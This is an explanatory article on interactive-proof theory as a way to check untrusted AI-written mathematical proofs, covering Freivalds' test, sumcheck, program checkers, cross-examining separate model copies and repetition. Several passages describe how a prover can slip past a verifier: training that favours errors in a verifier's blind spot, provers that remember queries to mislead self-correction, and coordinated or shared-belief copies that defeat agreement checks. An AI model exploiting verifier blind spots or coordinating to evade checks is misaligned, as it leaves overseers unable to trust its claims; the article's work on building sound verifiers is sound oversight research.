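# Cross-examining untrusted AI provers in mathematics, with verifiers that check verifiers

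## Provers, verifiers and the idea of checking the checker

In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted party questions a powerful, untrusted one and then decides whether to accept its claim. Computer scientists developed the theory in the mid-1980s to describe what a computer with limited time can safely learn from one with unlimited power. Researchers now also apply it to artificial intelligence, because large language models (programs that learn to produce text from huge quantities of it) write mathematical arguments that nobody can trust without checking.

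Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that the best publicly available models had begun to produce valid proofs of minor theorems that working mathematicians can use. Other AI-written proofs fail. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, observe that models do remarkably well on problems with a final answer, largely because developers can train them by comparing each answer with a known one, but that their reasoning is often flawed. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound, and a new theorem has no known answer to compare against.

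Someone who wants to use such a theorem may well be unable to prove it but still able to check it, because checking a proof can take far less work than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,051 requires a search, whereas confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Most mathematical claims are harder to check than that, and the theory is about how much a limited verifier can check by asking well-chosen questions.

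### What the verifier has to guarantee

The *prover* makes a claim and answers questions about it, and may be mistaken or dishonest. The *verifier*, a weaker but trusted party, questions the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim gets it accepted with high probability. The *soundness error* is the largest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted.

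Gozon and Tian (2026), in *Self-Proving LLMs*, the notes of a lecture by Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise at MIT, state the two conditions for a verifier V and a soundness error δ:

- Completeness: there is an honest prover P* such that, for every correct claim, V accepts with probability 1 when P* answers.
- Soundness: for every incorrect claim and every prover P, V accepts with probability at most δ.

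The probabilities come from the verifier's coin tosses. Completeness requires only that one good prover exist and, as Gozon and Tian point out, gives no method for computing that prover's answers. A model can therefore make a true claim and still fail to defend it. Soundness must hold against every prover, including those nobody has built yet.

### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

A test from 1977 illustrates both conditions with simple arithmetic. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. Let A have rows (1,2) and (3,4), and let B have rows (5,6) and (7,8). The bottom right entry of AB is 3×6 + 4×8 = 50, and the full product has rows (19,22) and (43,50). Suppose the prover claims that the product is a matrix C with rows (19,22) and (43,51), so one entry is wrong by 1.

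The verifier could multiply the matrices itself, but Freivalds' test takes less computation. The verifier chooses a vector r of zeros and ones by tossing a coin for each entry. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C = AB, the two are equal for every r. Here there are four possible vectors.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | accept |
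| (1,0) | (19,43) | (19,43) | accept |
| (0,1) | (22,50) | (22,51) | reject |
| (1,1) | (41,93) | (41,94) | reject |

The verifier catches the error in two of the four cases, and no wrong matrix gives the prover a better chance of escaping detection. The lecture notes by Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *Randomized Algorithms and Probabilistic Analysis*, prove this for arithmetic modulo 2, and the same argument works for ordinary whole numbers. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Suppose the verifier tosses the coin for position j of r last. The other terms in row i of Dr then have a fixed sum s, and the last toss adds either 0 or d to it. Since d is not zero, s and s + d cannot both be zero, so at least one of the two outcomes exposes the error.

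Freivalds' test therefore has completeness 1 and soundness error 1/2. Repeating it with fresh coins lowers the error, and so does drawing the entries of r from a wider range. With the digits 0 to 9, a wrong product passes at most one time in ten. The saving in work grows with the size of the matrices. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the schoolbook method needs a billion entry multiplications, while one run of the test needs about three million.

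The soundness error bounds how often the test accepts false claims. The chance that an accepted claim is false also depends on how often the prover is right. Suppose a prover makes 100 claims about matrix products, of which only 10 are true. If the test is run once on each claim, it accepts all 10 true claims and, at worst, an average of 45 of the 90 false ones. In that worst case, most of the accepted claims are false.

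### Why soundness covers every prover

A lazy verifier might skip the coin tosses and always use r = (1,0), so that Cr is just the first column of C. If the prover's mistakes fall at random on one of the four entries, this verifier catches half of them on average, the same rate as the proper test. But a prover can exploit the fixed r by putting every error in the second column. The lazy verifier will accept all of them, so its soundness error is 1.

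The second column is a *blind spot*, where the verifier misses an error every time, however often it repeats the test. A prover can end up in a blind spot without intending to deceive. If developers reward a model whenever a verifier accepts its answer, training favours whatever passes, and an error that always passes earns the full reward. A verifier's average detection rate on past mistakes doesn't protect against this, because the mistakes change once the model is trained to get its answers accepted.

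Gozon and Tian make a related distinction between average-case and worst-case trust in a model. A benchmark score of 90% describes average performance over a collection of problems, but the user wants to know whether to believe a particular answer. A proved bound on the soundness error holds for each input separately, because the probability is taken over the verifier's random choices rather than the choice of problem.

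### Proofs by question and answer

In Freivalds' test, the verifier asks the prover nothing after the claim, and could have found the answer alone, only more slowly. Other claims require the verifier to question the prover. Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials*, gives the example of a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. A prover can show that such a route exists by writing it down. Nobody knows of a short certificate that works in general for showing that no such route exists.

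In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) widened the notion of proof to cover claims that lack a written certificate or whose certificate reveals too much. They contrasted proofs that can be "written down in a book" with proofs that can be "explained in class", where listeners may ask questions at crucial points. In their model, the prover has unlimited computing power, but the verifier must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length.

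In one of their examples, the prover claims that 3 is not a square modulo 7, meaning that no square number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. The verifier secretly picks a random z from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin. It sends the prover the remainder of z² if the coin lands heads, or the remainder of 3z² if it lands tails. The prover then has to say how the coin landed.

The squares leave remainders 1, 2 and 4, and three times a square leaves 3, 5 or 6, so a capable prover can always tell which kind of message it received. If the claim were instead that 2 is not a square, which is false, both kinds of message would take the values 1, 2 and 4 with the same frequencies. The message would carry no information about the coin, so even an all-powerful prover could only guess, and would be right half the time. The probability that a prover defending a false claim answers n such questions correctly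 is 1 in 2ⁿ.

With a modulus of 7, the verifier could list the squares itself. For a large modulus whose factors it does not have, no efficient method is known for identifying them, but the questions work just as well. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff stress in the journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), that the verifier need not trust the prover or know how it works, so long as it can trust its own coin tosses.

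Babai (1985) independently developed a similar system in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*. Babai and Moran (1988) later described it as a game between King Arthur, the verifier, and the wizard Merlin, the prover, whose intellect Arthur recognises but whose word he does not accept. Merlin sees Arthur's coin tosses, so the protocol for squares would not work unchanged. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser nevertheless showed that the two systems can prove the same claims, though by different protocols. Babai and Moran treat a proof as a process of convincing a distrustful party, which requires the verifier to toss the coins.

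Two ways of strengthening such questioning are common in the literature. *Cross-examination* means asking the same prover, or a separate copy of it, further questions whose answers must be consistent with the earlier ones. *Repetition* means running the same test several times with fresh randomness, either one after another (sequential) or all at once (parallel).

### Exact and learned verifiers

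Everything so far assumes an *exact verifier*, a fixed algorithm with a proved soundness error. Gozon and Tian describe it as ordinary code that a person writes and then proves complete and sound by hand. This is feasible for matrix products but much harder for a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, because no one has an algorithm that decides whether a paragraph follows from the one before. Mathematicians can avoid the problem by writing a *formal proof* in a language such as Lean, where a program checks every step. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* described a start-up that used AI to translate a modern proof into this form.

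The alternative is a *learned verifier*, a trained or prompted model whose error rates researchers can only measure. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies the case where the prover and verifier are both neural networks and the verifier has to learn how to question the prover.

*Prover-verifier games improve* (2024) uses a looser definition of soundness, under which a verifier must reject all incorrect solutions from adversarial provers "of the same model class as the helpful one". This set is much smaller than the set of all possible provers, so a verifier that meets the condition today may fail against a larger model later. Even the smaller set is too large to test in full. Experiments can only measure how often a verifier misses errors from particular provers on particular problems, and this kind of average made the lazy verifier look reliable.

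At best, human judges also have only measured error rates. Theorists often model human judgement as an *oracle*, a source of answers that a procedure can consult but not inspect. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated over time and between judges. Asking a second person, or the same person twice, may therefore reproduce the mistake.

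### A verifier for the verifiers

If a verifier can have blind spots, an obvious response is to have something else check it. In this design, one or more *first-level verifiers* question the prover or read its proof, and each returns a verdict, perhaps with a record of what it did. A *second-level verifier* then checks their work or verdicts before anyone relies on the claim. "Verifier of verifiers" describes this arrangement but is not the name of an established protocol. Some papers call the second-level verifier a *meta-verifier*. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a reader's notes on the mathematics model of that name, chrisg777 explains that its developers added one because scoring the verifier's grades alone did not penalise it for giving wrong reasons.

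A second-level verifier can compare the verdicts of several verifiers or audit their records. Suppose two lazy verifiers check the matrix product, one always using the vector (1,0) and the other always using (0,1). Given the false entry 51, the first accepts and the second rejects, so comparing their verdicts shows that something is wrong. If both always use (1,0), both accept and the comparison reveals nothing. An audit of their records over many claims would still reveal the problem, because the same vector appears every time.

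Randomised proofs are hard to audit, a problem Babai and Moran noticed in a different setting. Such a proof is convincing only if the verifier tossed the coins, so third parties have trouble accepting the outcome afterwards. A record of one run with r = (1,0) looks the same whether the vector came from fair coins or the verifier chose it to let the claim through. Babai and Moran suggest using random strings that everyone has agreed on, a generally trusted coin tosser, or a committee with at least one trustworthy member.

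The second-level verifier may itself be wrong, and so may a third. Where the checks are exact, the chain can end in a small checker. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built fast checkers for the output of untrusted solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. The tool Verus verified those checkers, but Verus itself relies on a solver, z3. The project therefore required a certificate for each relevant answer from z3 and counted a query as certified only when separate checkers accepted its certificate.

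Even then, a certificate showed only that the constraints were contradictory. It did not show that they had the meaning intended in Verus, so the agents also had to validate the last step of the translation from program to constraints. A learned verifier at the second level provides no such certificate, and its blind spots, including any it shares with the level below, still have to be measured.

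Three kinds of evidence help show how much of this still holds when the prover, the verifier or both are AI models. Proofs from complexity theory cover every prover strategy, as long as the verifier behaves as the theorem assumes. Experiments with language models don't rely on that assumption, and they report error rates for the systems and problems tested. Observed practice shows how mathematicians and companies check AI-written proofs today, usually without a count of the errors they missed.

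## Theory: how cross-checking exposes a false answer

A verifier that cannot work out an answer alone can ask the prover for further answers that must be consistent with the first. If the first answer is false, the prover must either contradict it later or keep giving false answers. The questioning exposes a false answer when it leads to a question the verifier can answer alone, because a prover that has stayed consistent will get that question wrong.

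### The sumcheck protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the best-known method of this kind around 1990. Their *sumcheck protocol* checks a claim about the sum of a polynomial over all inputs made of zeros and ones. Thaler, in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, illustrates it with the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

There are eight such inputs. The value of g is 1 at (0,1,1), 2 at (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), 3 at (1,0,1), 4 at (1,1,1) and 0 at the other three, so the sum is 12. A verifier could easily add eight values. With 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ values to add, but the protocol would need only 100 rounds.

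All calculations here are modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. Because 101 is prime, the 101 remainders form a *field*, a number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by anything except zero. The protocol relies on a theorem that Katz states at the start of *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications*: over a field, a nonzero polynomial in one variable whose highest power is d has at most d roots. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points, because their difference is zero wherever they agree.

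An honest run goes as follows.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 12. It keeps x₁ as a variable X, adds up g over the four choices of x₂ and x₃, and sends the result, 8X³ + 2X + 1. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 11, add up to 12. It then picks a random point, say 2, and finds that the polynomial equals 69 there.
2. The prover must now show that g(2, x₂, x₃) sums to 69 over the two remaining variables. It sends 34 + X, where X stands for x₂. The verifier checks that 34 + 35 = 69, picks the random point 3 and gets 37.
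3. For x₃ the prover sends 16 + 5X. The verifier checks that 16 + 21 = 37, picks the random point 10 and gets 66.
4. The verifier calculates g(2, 3, 10) for itself. The answer is 16 + 20 + 30 = 66, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 13. The verifier would immediately reject the honest polynomial, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. So the prover has to send a different one, such as 8X³ + 3X + 1, whose values 1 and 12 add up to 13. At the random point 2, this polynomial equals 71, while the true value is 69. The prover has passed the first check, but it now has to defend a false claim about a smaller sum, and the same thing happens in each later round.

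| Variable | Sum to defend | Prover sends | True polynomial | Random point | Prover's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 13 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 2 | 71 | 69 |
| x₂ | 71 | 34 + 3X | 34 + X | 3 | 43 | 37 |
| x₃ | 43 | 16 + 11X | 16 + 5X | 10 | 25 | 66 |

By the end, the prover's answers imply that g(2, 3, 10) is 25. The verifier calculates 66 and rejects.

The prover escapes only if the verifier picks a random point where the false and true polynomials agree. It can improve its chances by adding 37(X − 2)(X − 3)(X − 4) to the honest first message. The false polynomial's values at 0 and 1 then add up to 13 modulo 101, and it agrees with the true one at 2, 3 and 4. If the verifier picks one of those points, the prover can answer every later question truthfully and the verifier will accept the false sum.

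Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 can agree at no more than three points. The highest power of both x₂ and x₃ in g is 1, so in each of those rounds the prover's false polynomial can match the true one at no more than one point. The total soundness error is therefore at most 3/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 5/101, or about 5%. A larger field reduces this error, and Thaler notes that practical applications often use fields with between 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ elements.

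This bound holds only if the prover sends each polynomial before it learns the random point. Otherwise it could choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at that point. The verifier must also reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. Without this check, the prover could add 1 − (X − 1)¹⁰⁰ to the honest first message. Modulo 101, that expression equals 1 at X = 1 and 0 at every other point, so the prover could claim 13 and avoid detection unless the verifier happened to pick 1.

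The false answers in the table never contradict one another because they are exactly what an honest prover would send for a different polynomial, g + x₁x₂x₃, whose sum really is 13. Wang describes this strategy and points out that only the verifier's own calculation of g at the end can expose it. Without that calculation, the verifier could check that the answers fit some polynomial, but not that the polynomial is g.

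### What IP = PSPACE adds

Lund and his co-authors used sumcheck, a method for sums of polynomials, to count the solutions of logical formulas. They replaced NOT x with 1 − x, x AND y with xy, and x OR y with x + y − xy. The resulting polynomial equals 1 on every assignment of zeros and ones that satisfies the formula and 0 on all the others, so its sum over all assignments is the number of solutions. For example, the formula "x or y, but not x and not y" becomes (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y), which is zero on all four inputs.

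The claim that a formula has no solution becomes the claim that a sum counting its solutions is zero, provided the field is large enough that a nonzero count cannot wrap round to zero. This lets a prover prove claims that have no known short certificate, such as the claim that no route through a network visits every point exactly once. The prover converts the network into a formula and defends the claim that the sum is zero.

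Adi Shamir extended the method in 1990 to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the input, with no limit on time. Researchers already knew that interactive proofs could not go further, because a computer can work out the prover's best strategy within that much memory. The result is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier.

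The class covers a wide range of mathematical claims, such as the claim that a statement has no formal proof of at most 10,000 symbols. Nobody could search through all the candidate proofs, yet a sufficiently powerful prover could convince a verifier that none exists in time polynomial in that length. But both parties must be able to write the claim out as a computation, and they can't do this if it depends on an oracle, meaning a judgement they can only consult. Hartmanis, Håstad and colleagues (1992) showed that the equality fails for almost all oracles.

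The theorem also demands a lot of work from the prover. In the protocol for counting solutions, that work roughly doubles with each additional variable. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum later found a version for ordinary computations that avoids this doubling. They arrange the computation in layers of additions and multiplications and apply sumcheck to one layer at a time, starting from the output. Each round turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below, until the claim is about the input, which the verifier already has. Wang explains that the prover's running time is then polynomial in the size of the computation.

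Gozon and Tian doubt that language models, which are trained on natural language, will produce the kind of proof used to show IP = PSPACE. It requires the prover to send coefficients of polynomials that encode the problem. This could undermine completeness in practice, but it doesn't affect soundness.

Gozon and Tian also observe that a user who asks a model follow-up questions to find a contradiction may still have little idea whether the original answer was right. In the false sumcheck run, for example, the prover's answers were all consistent with one another, so a verifier that checked only for contradictions would have accepted the false claim.

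### Programs that check and correct themselves

The honest prover in an interactive proof may need more computing power than finding the answer takes. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan looked for tests without this drawback. Their *program checker*, introduced in 1989, tests a program's answer on one input by running the same program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts. If the program's answer on the original input is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability.

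Suppose a program has to decide whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from the labels on their points. If it answers that they differ, the checker picks one by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels, and asks whether the shuffled network is the same as G. If the networks do differ, a correct program always identifies the one the checker picked. If they are really the same, the shuffled network could equally have come from either, so the program contradicts its earlier answer half the time. If the program instead answers that the networks are the same, the checker asks further questions to match their points one by one, then confirms the match without relying on the program.

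*Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) shows how to recover right answers from a program that is sometimes wrong. For example, let f(x) = 17x modulo 101 stand in for a function that is slow to compute. Suppose a program P gets 10 of the 101 inputs wrong, including 5, for which it returns 86 instead of 85. Running P on 5 again gives 86 again.

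Because f is linear, f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), so the verifier can find f(5) without querying the program at 5. It picks a random r and computes P(5 + r) − P(r). With r = 40, the program returns 58 for 45 and 74 for 40. The difference is −16, which is 85 modulo 101.

Taken separately, 5 + r and r are each equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs. Each therefore has a 10/101 chance of being an input the program gets wrong, so both answers are right with probability at least 81/101, about 80%. The verifier can repeat the procedure with fresh values of r and take the most common result. This works even if an adversary chooses which inputs the program gets wrong, as long as there are few of them and they don't change between queries.

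To check that errors are rare, the verifier picks x and y at random and tests whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). If this *linearity test* seldom fails, P must agree with some linear function on most inputs. But it may be the wrong function, since a program that computes 18x also passes every time. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) therefore adds a second test, which checks whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + f(1) at random values of z. For this test the verifier must know one true value, f(1) = 17, which lets it reject 18x at once. This known value serves the same purpose as the final calculation of g in sumcheck.

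For multiplication modulo a given number, Warmbrand describes a tester that passes programs that are wrong on at most 1 input in 864 and fails those that are wrong on at least 1 in 16, with whatever confidence the user chooses. It may pass or fail programs with error rates in between. The corrector splits both factors at random, x into x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂, and uses the program to compute the four products x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂. If the program is wrong on at most 1 input in 16, all four products are right with probability at least 3/4.

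The method works because a question about one input can be turned into questions about random inputs, whose answers combine in a known way. This property, called *random self-reducibility*, holds for integer multiplication, matrix multiplication over a finite field and several other numerical problems. Nobody knows how to do this for a typical mathematical lemma. Rewording a question about the lemma doesn't produce a random mathematical question, and a model that misunderstands the lemma may get every rewording wrong.

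Self-correction also assumes that P is a fixed function, so its answer to 45 doesn't depend on whether it was just asked about 40. A prover that remembers earlier queries can violate this assumption. It can't infer the original question from 40 or 45 alone, but from both it can infer that the verifier may want f(5). After returning 74 for 40, it can return 59 for 45, and the verifier will calculate 86. Such a prover can mislead the verifier about any input it chooses, even if it makes no mistakes on random inputs.

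### Separate provers

Police deal with this problem by questioning suspects in separate rooms. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) brought a similar arrangement into complexity theory. They wanted proofs for cryptography that reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim, without having to assume that some computation is too hard. In their model, the provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once questioning begins.

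*On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, connected this arrangement to a simpler one, with a single prover whose answers are fixed in a table before the questioning starts. Each answer depends only on the current question, not on earlier ones. Suppose a verifier's test has k questions, and no table can get a false claim accepted with probability greater than s. An ordinary prover can adapt its later answers to the earlier questions, so the bound s does not apply to it.

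With two provers, A and B, the verifier can recover part of the bound. It asks A all k questions, then asks B only one of them, chosen at random. It accepts if A's answers pass the test and B's answer matches A's answer to the same question.

Because B sees a single question, its strategy amounts to a table T. (If the provers use shared random numbers, it is enough to consider the numbers that serve them best.) When the claim is false, the verifier's coin tosses produce a test that T would fail with probability at least 1 − s. In such a test, A has two options. It can give exactly the answers in T, and fail. Or it can depart from T on at least one of the k questions, in which case the verifier has a chance of at least 1/k of putting that question to B and finding the mismatch. The verifier therefore rejects a false claim with probability at least

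(1 − s)/k.

This guarantee is weak. With k = 3 and s = 1/2, the verifier may reject a false claim only one time in six, which leaves a soundness error of 5/6, or about 0.83.

Provers can reach this figure in a small example. Let x, y and z each be 0 or 1, and suppose the provers claim that the sum x + y + z is both even and odd. The verifier picks half of the claim to test by tossing a coin, tells A which half it is, and asks A for the values of x, y and z. It then asks B for one of these values, chosen at random, without telling B which half it is testing. Any fixed values satisfy exactly one half of the claim, so s = 1/2.

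The provers agree in advance that all three numbers are 0. When the verifier tests whether the sum is even, they keep to these values and pass. When it tests whether the sum is odd, A changes x to 1. B contradicts A only if the verifier asks B about x, which happens one time in three. The provers pass with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6.

If the verifier told B which half it was testing, B could make the same change as A, and they would always agree. The method depends on B knowing less than A about the purpose of the question. The verifier can lower the remaining error by repeating the test, as long as it keeps the provers apart.

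László Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that with two separate provers, a polynomial-time verifier can check any claim that has a written proof of up to exponential length, far too long for the verifier to read. Their protocol relies mainly on sumcheck. The provers encode the long proof as a polynomial, and A defends the claim that every step in the proof is correct. At the end, the verifier needs the polynomial's value at a random point, which it cannot calculate alone, so it asks B. It also tests whether B's answers come from a polynomial of low degree, much as the linearity test checks whether a program's answers come from a linear function.

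### Copies of one model

The argument for (1 − s)/k does not require A and B to make different mistakes. The provers may plan every answer together beforehand, so two copies of one language model qualify, even though they share training and errors. But neither copy may see the other's questions or answers. A model that starts each conversation from the same state and keeps no record of earlier ones meets this condition.

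Cross-checking fails if B's answer can depend on what A was asked. This can happen if B can read notes that A left in a common file, or if the developer updates the model between the two conversations. The verifier can also cause it by including A's transcript in B's prompt, or by phrasing B's question so that it reveals the rest of the test.

A verifier cannot confirm the separation from outside. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* about their protocol, which checks proofs that a logical formula has no solution. Because a verifier cannot establish that a prover is memoryless or that two provers are independent, they consider such protocols adequate for safety but unsuitable where security is needed. A user who runs the model on their own machine can erase its memory and cut its connections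 between questions, but a customer of a remote service has to trust the provider to do so.

With that much control, the user no longer needs B. The verifier can put each of the k questions to a fresh copy that sees only that question. Every answer then comes from a fixed table, and the original bound s applies. In the even-and-odd example, the soundness error falls from 5/6 to 1/2. Random variation in the model's answers can't raise a false claim's chance of passing above s, because a random strategy is an average over fixed ones, and each of those passes with probability at most s.

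Checking whether copies agree is a much weaker procedure. Suppose a user asks two copies whether a lemma is true and accepts it if both say yes. Provers can arrange in advance to say yes to everything, so the soundness error s is 1, and (1 − s)/k is zero however many questions the verifier asks. Even without a plan or any communication, copies of a model will agree on a false answer if training has left them with the same false belief.

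Using a different program gives no guarantee either. Warmbrand warns against relying on a second program to test the first, because a mistake in one programmer's code is likely to appear in the other's. In the two-prover test, comparing answers only holds A to a fixed set of answers, so the verifier still needs a test that a false set would fail.

When a proof is written in ordinary prose, questioning separate copies of the prover can expose an argument that changes its meaning along the way. Suppose a proof needs a constant c to be less than 1 in one step and greater than 1 in another. A copy defending either step can choose the value that step needs. A second copy that has the proof but doesn't know which step is in dispute must commit to one value, which will conflict with one of the two defences. Proposals for debate between AI systems use cross-examination in a similar way. But if both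 copies wrongly believe that a series converges, they can give the same answer every time, and the verifier will need another way to find out that it diverges.

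## Theory: how repeated questioning lowers the error

A single run of a test often has too high a chance of error. Freivalds' test accepts a wrong matrix product up to half the time, and the two-prover test of the even-and-odd claim can accept that claim five times in six. The simplest remedy is to repeat the test with new random choices and accept only if every run passes.

### One run after another

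Suppose a test has soundness error s and the verifier runs it k times in sequence. A prover with a false claim passes the first run with probability at most s. If it passes, it passes the second with probability at most s, and so on. The probability that it passes all k runs is therefore at most sᵏ. Twenty runs of a test with error 1/2 reduce the error to less than one in a million. If the error is 5/6, it takes 26 runs to bring it below 1%.

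Remembering earlier runs and changing strategy doesn't help the prover, because the bound s covers every strategy and past runs carry no information about the next coin tosses. The runs need not be independent, as long as s bounds the chance of passing the next run after any history.

Repetition also makes an accepted claim more likely to be true. In the earlier example of 100 claims about matrix products, only 10 of them true, one run of Freivalds' test could accept 45 false claims on average. Requiring each claim to pass ten runs lowers that average to less than 0.1, and all 10 true claims still pass.

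### Tests that err both ways

Many tests also sometimes reject true claims. Suppose a true claim passes at least 80% of runs and a false one at most 40%. Requiring 20 passes in a row would reject nearly every false claim, but a true claim might pass all 20 only 1.2% of the time.

The verifier can instead run the test 100 times and accept if at least 60 runs pass. A true claim should pass about 80 runs or more, and a false one about 40 or fewer, so either kind of mistake requires a deviation of about 20 runs. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the pass rate over n runs differs from its expected value by t or more in a given direction by exp(−2nt²). With n = 100 and t = 0.2, each error probability is at most exp(−8), or about 0.0003.

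If the two pass rates differ by g and the threshold lies halfway between them, the bound is exp(−ng²/2). The number of runs needed to reach a given bound grows with the inverse square of the gap. A gap of 2 percentage points would need 40,000 runs to reach the same bound as 100 runs with a gap of 40 points.

These figures assume that each true claim has an 80% chance of passing each run. If instead 80% of true claims always pass and the other 20% never do, the average pass rate is the same, but repeating the runs doesn't help the claims that fail. A language model could easily behave like this, since it may be able to defend some of its true claims and not others.

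### Parallel runs against a single prover

Sequential repetition is slow when each run takes many rounds. The verifier can save time by doing all k runs at once, sending the first question of every run together, then the second, and so on. But the prover then sees several questions before it answers any of them, so its answer in one run can depend on a question from another.

A single prover with unlimited computing power gains nothing from this. Babai and Moran proved it for their games between Arthur and Merlin, and Oded Goldreich proved it for interactive proofs in general. The proof works backwards from the end of the protocol. Give each position in a run a value, the highest probability with which any prover can still pass from there. The probability of passing all the runs from a set of positions is then at most the product of their values:

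- At the end, every value is 0 or 1. The prover passes all the runs only if every value is 1, which is exactly when the product is 1.
- Before a message from the verifier, a position's value is an average over the verifier's coins. Separate runs use separate coins, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages.
- Before a message from the prover, the value is the maximum over the messages it could send. A product of non-negative numbers is largest when each factor is as large as possible, so the prover may as well treat each run separately.

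Each run starts with a value of at most s, so the error is again at most sᵏ.

### Provers with limited computing power

Some protocols are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, usually because cheating would require breaking a code. Computer scientists call them *interactive arguments*, as opposed to interactive proofs. Sequential repetition generally lowers their error too, but parallel repetition can fail to lower it at all.

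Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor published the first counterexamples in *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?* (1997). Under common cryptographic assumptions, for every k there is a four-message argument whose soundness error is 1/2 and remains 1/2 after k parallel runs. The protocol depends on k, so this leaves open whether more than k runs would help. Pietrzak and Wikström resolved this question in *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (2012) with a single eight-round argument whose error stays above a constant for any polynomial number of parallel runs.

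Slides by Haitner (2009) illustrate the failure for two runs with locked safes. The verifier locks a random bit in a safe and sends it to the prover. The prover must reply with a different safe, and then both parties open theirs. The verifier accepts if the bits match. A prover with a false claim has no way to see inside the verifier's safe, so it passes one run half the time. (With a true claim, an honest prover would have the extra information it needs to pass.)

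In two parallel runs, the cheating prover receives two safes, containing the bits b₁ and b₂. It sends the second safe back as its answer in the first run, and the first safe as its answer in the second. When the verifier opens its safes, the prover can open its own answers too. The verifier accepts both runs if b₁ = b₂, which happens half the time, so the second run does not lower the error. If the runs were sequential, the trick would fail because the prover would have to answer the first run before the second safe existed.

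*A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* (Haitner) fixes this with a small change to the verifier. In each of the protocol's m rounds, the verifier stops and accepts with probability 1/(2m), and otherwise continues as before. This change never makes it less likely to accept a true claim. The verifier reaches the end with probability at least 1/2, so an error of ε rises to at most (1 + ε)/2, for example from 1/2 to 3/4. Repeating the modified protocol in parallel then does lower the error.

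The repair works because of how such theorems are proved, even though it makes the verifier accept some claims without finishing the test. The proof turns a prover that cheats in k parallel runs into one that cheats in a single run by simulating the other k − 1 verifiers. To choose its answers, this prover has to estimate how the real verifier might continue, which depends on coin flips it cannot see. If the verifier might stop at any moment, the prover can base its estimate on the case where the verifier stops now and sends nothing more. Haitner shows that this rarely distorts the estimate by much.

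The guarantee is much weaker than sᵏ. Its exponent is proportional to k/m⁴, so a protocol with twice as many rounds needs 16 times as many runs for the same bound. The formula also contains an unspecified constant and holds only for large enough inputs, so a user cannot calculate from it how many runs a particular claim needs.

### Two provers at once

Parallel repetition is also less effective when the verifier questions two separate provers. Uriel Feige found a game that shows this. The verifier sends a random bit x to prover A and a random bit y to prover B. Each must name one of the two provers and state the bit that prover received. They win if both give the same correct answer. Whichever prover they name, the other has to guess that prover's bit, so they can win at most half the time.

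Now suppose the verifier plays two games at once, sending x₁ and x₂ to A and y₁ and y₂ to B. The provers agree to name A in the first game and B in the second. In both games, A states x₁ as the bit and B states y₂. In the first game, A is certainly right and B is right if y₂ = x₁. In the second, B is certainly right and A is right if x₁ = y₂. Both games depend on the same guess, that x₁ = y₂, so the provers win both with probability 1/2 rather than 1/4.

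Ran Raz proved that the error nevertheless falls exponentially as the number of parallel runs grows. If the soundness error of a one-round test is 1 − ε, with ε at most 1/2, then after k parallel runs it is at most

(1 − εᶜ)^Ω(k/L),

where L is the length of the provers' answers, c is a constant, and Ω(k/L) stands for at least some fixed multiple of k/L. The provers gain from longer answers and from small values of ε.

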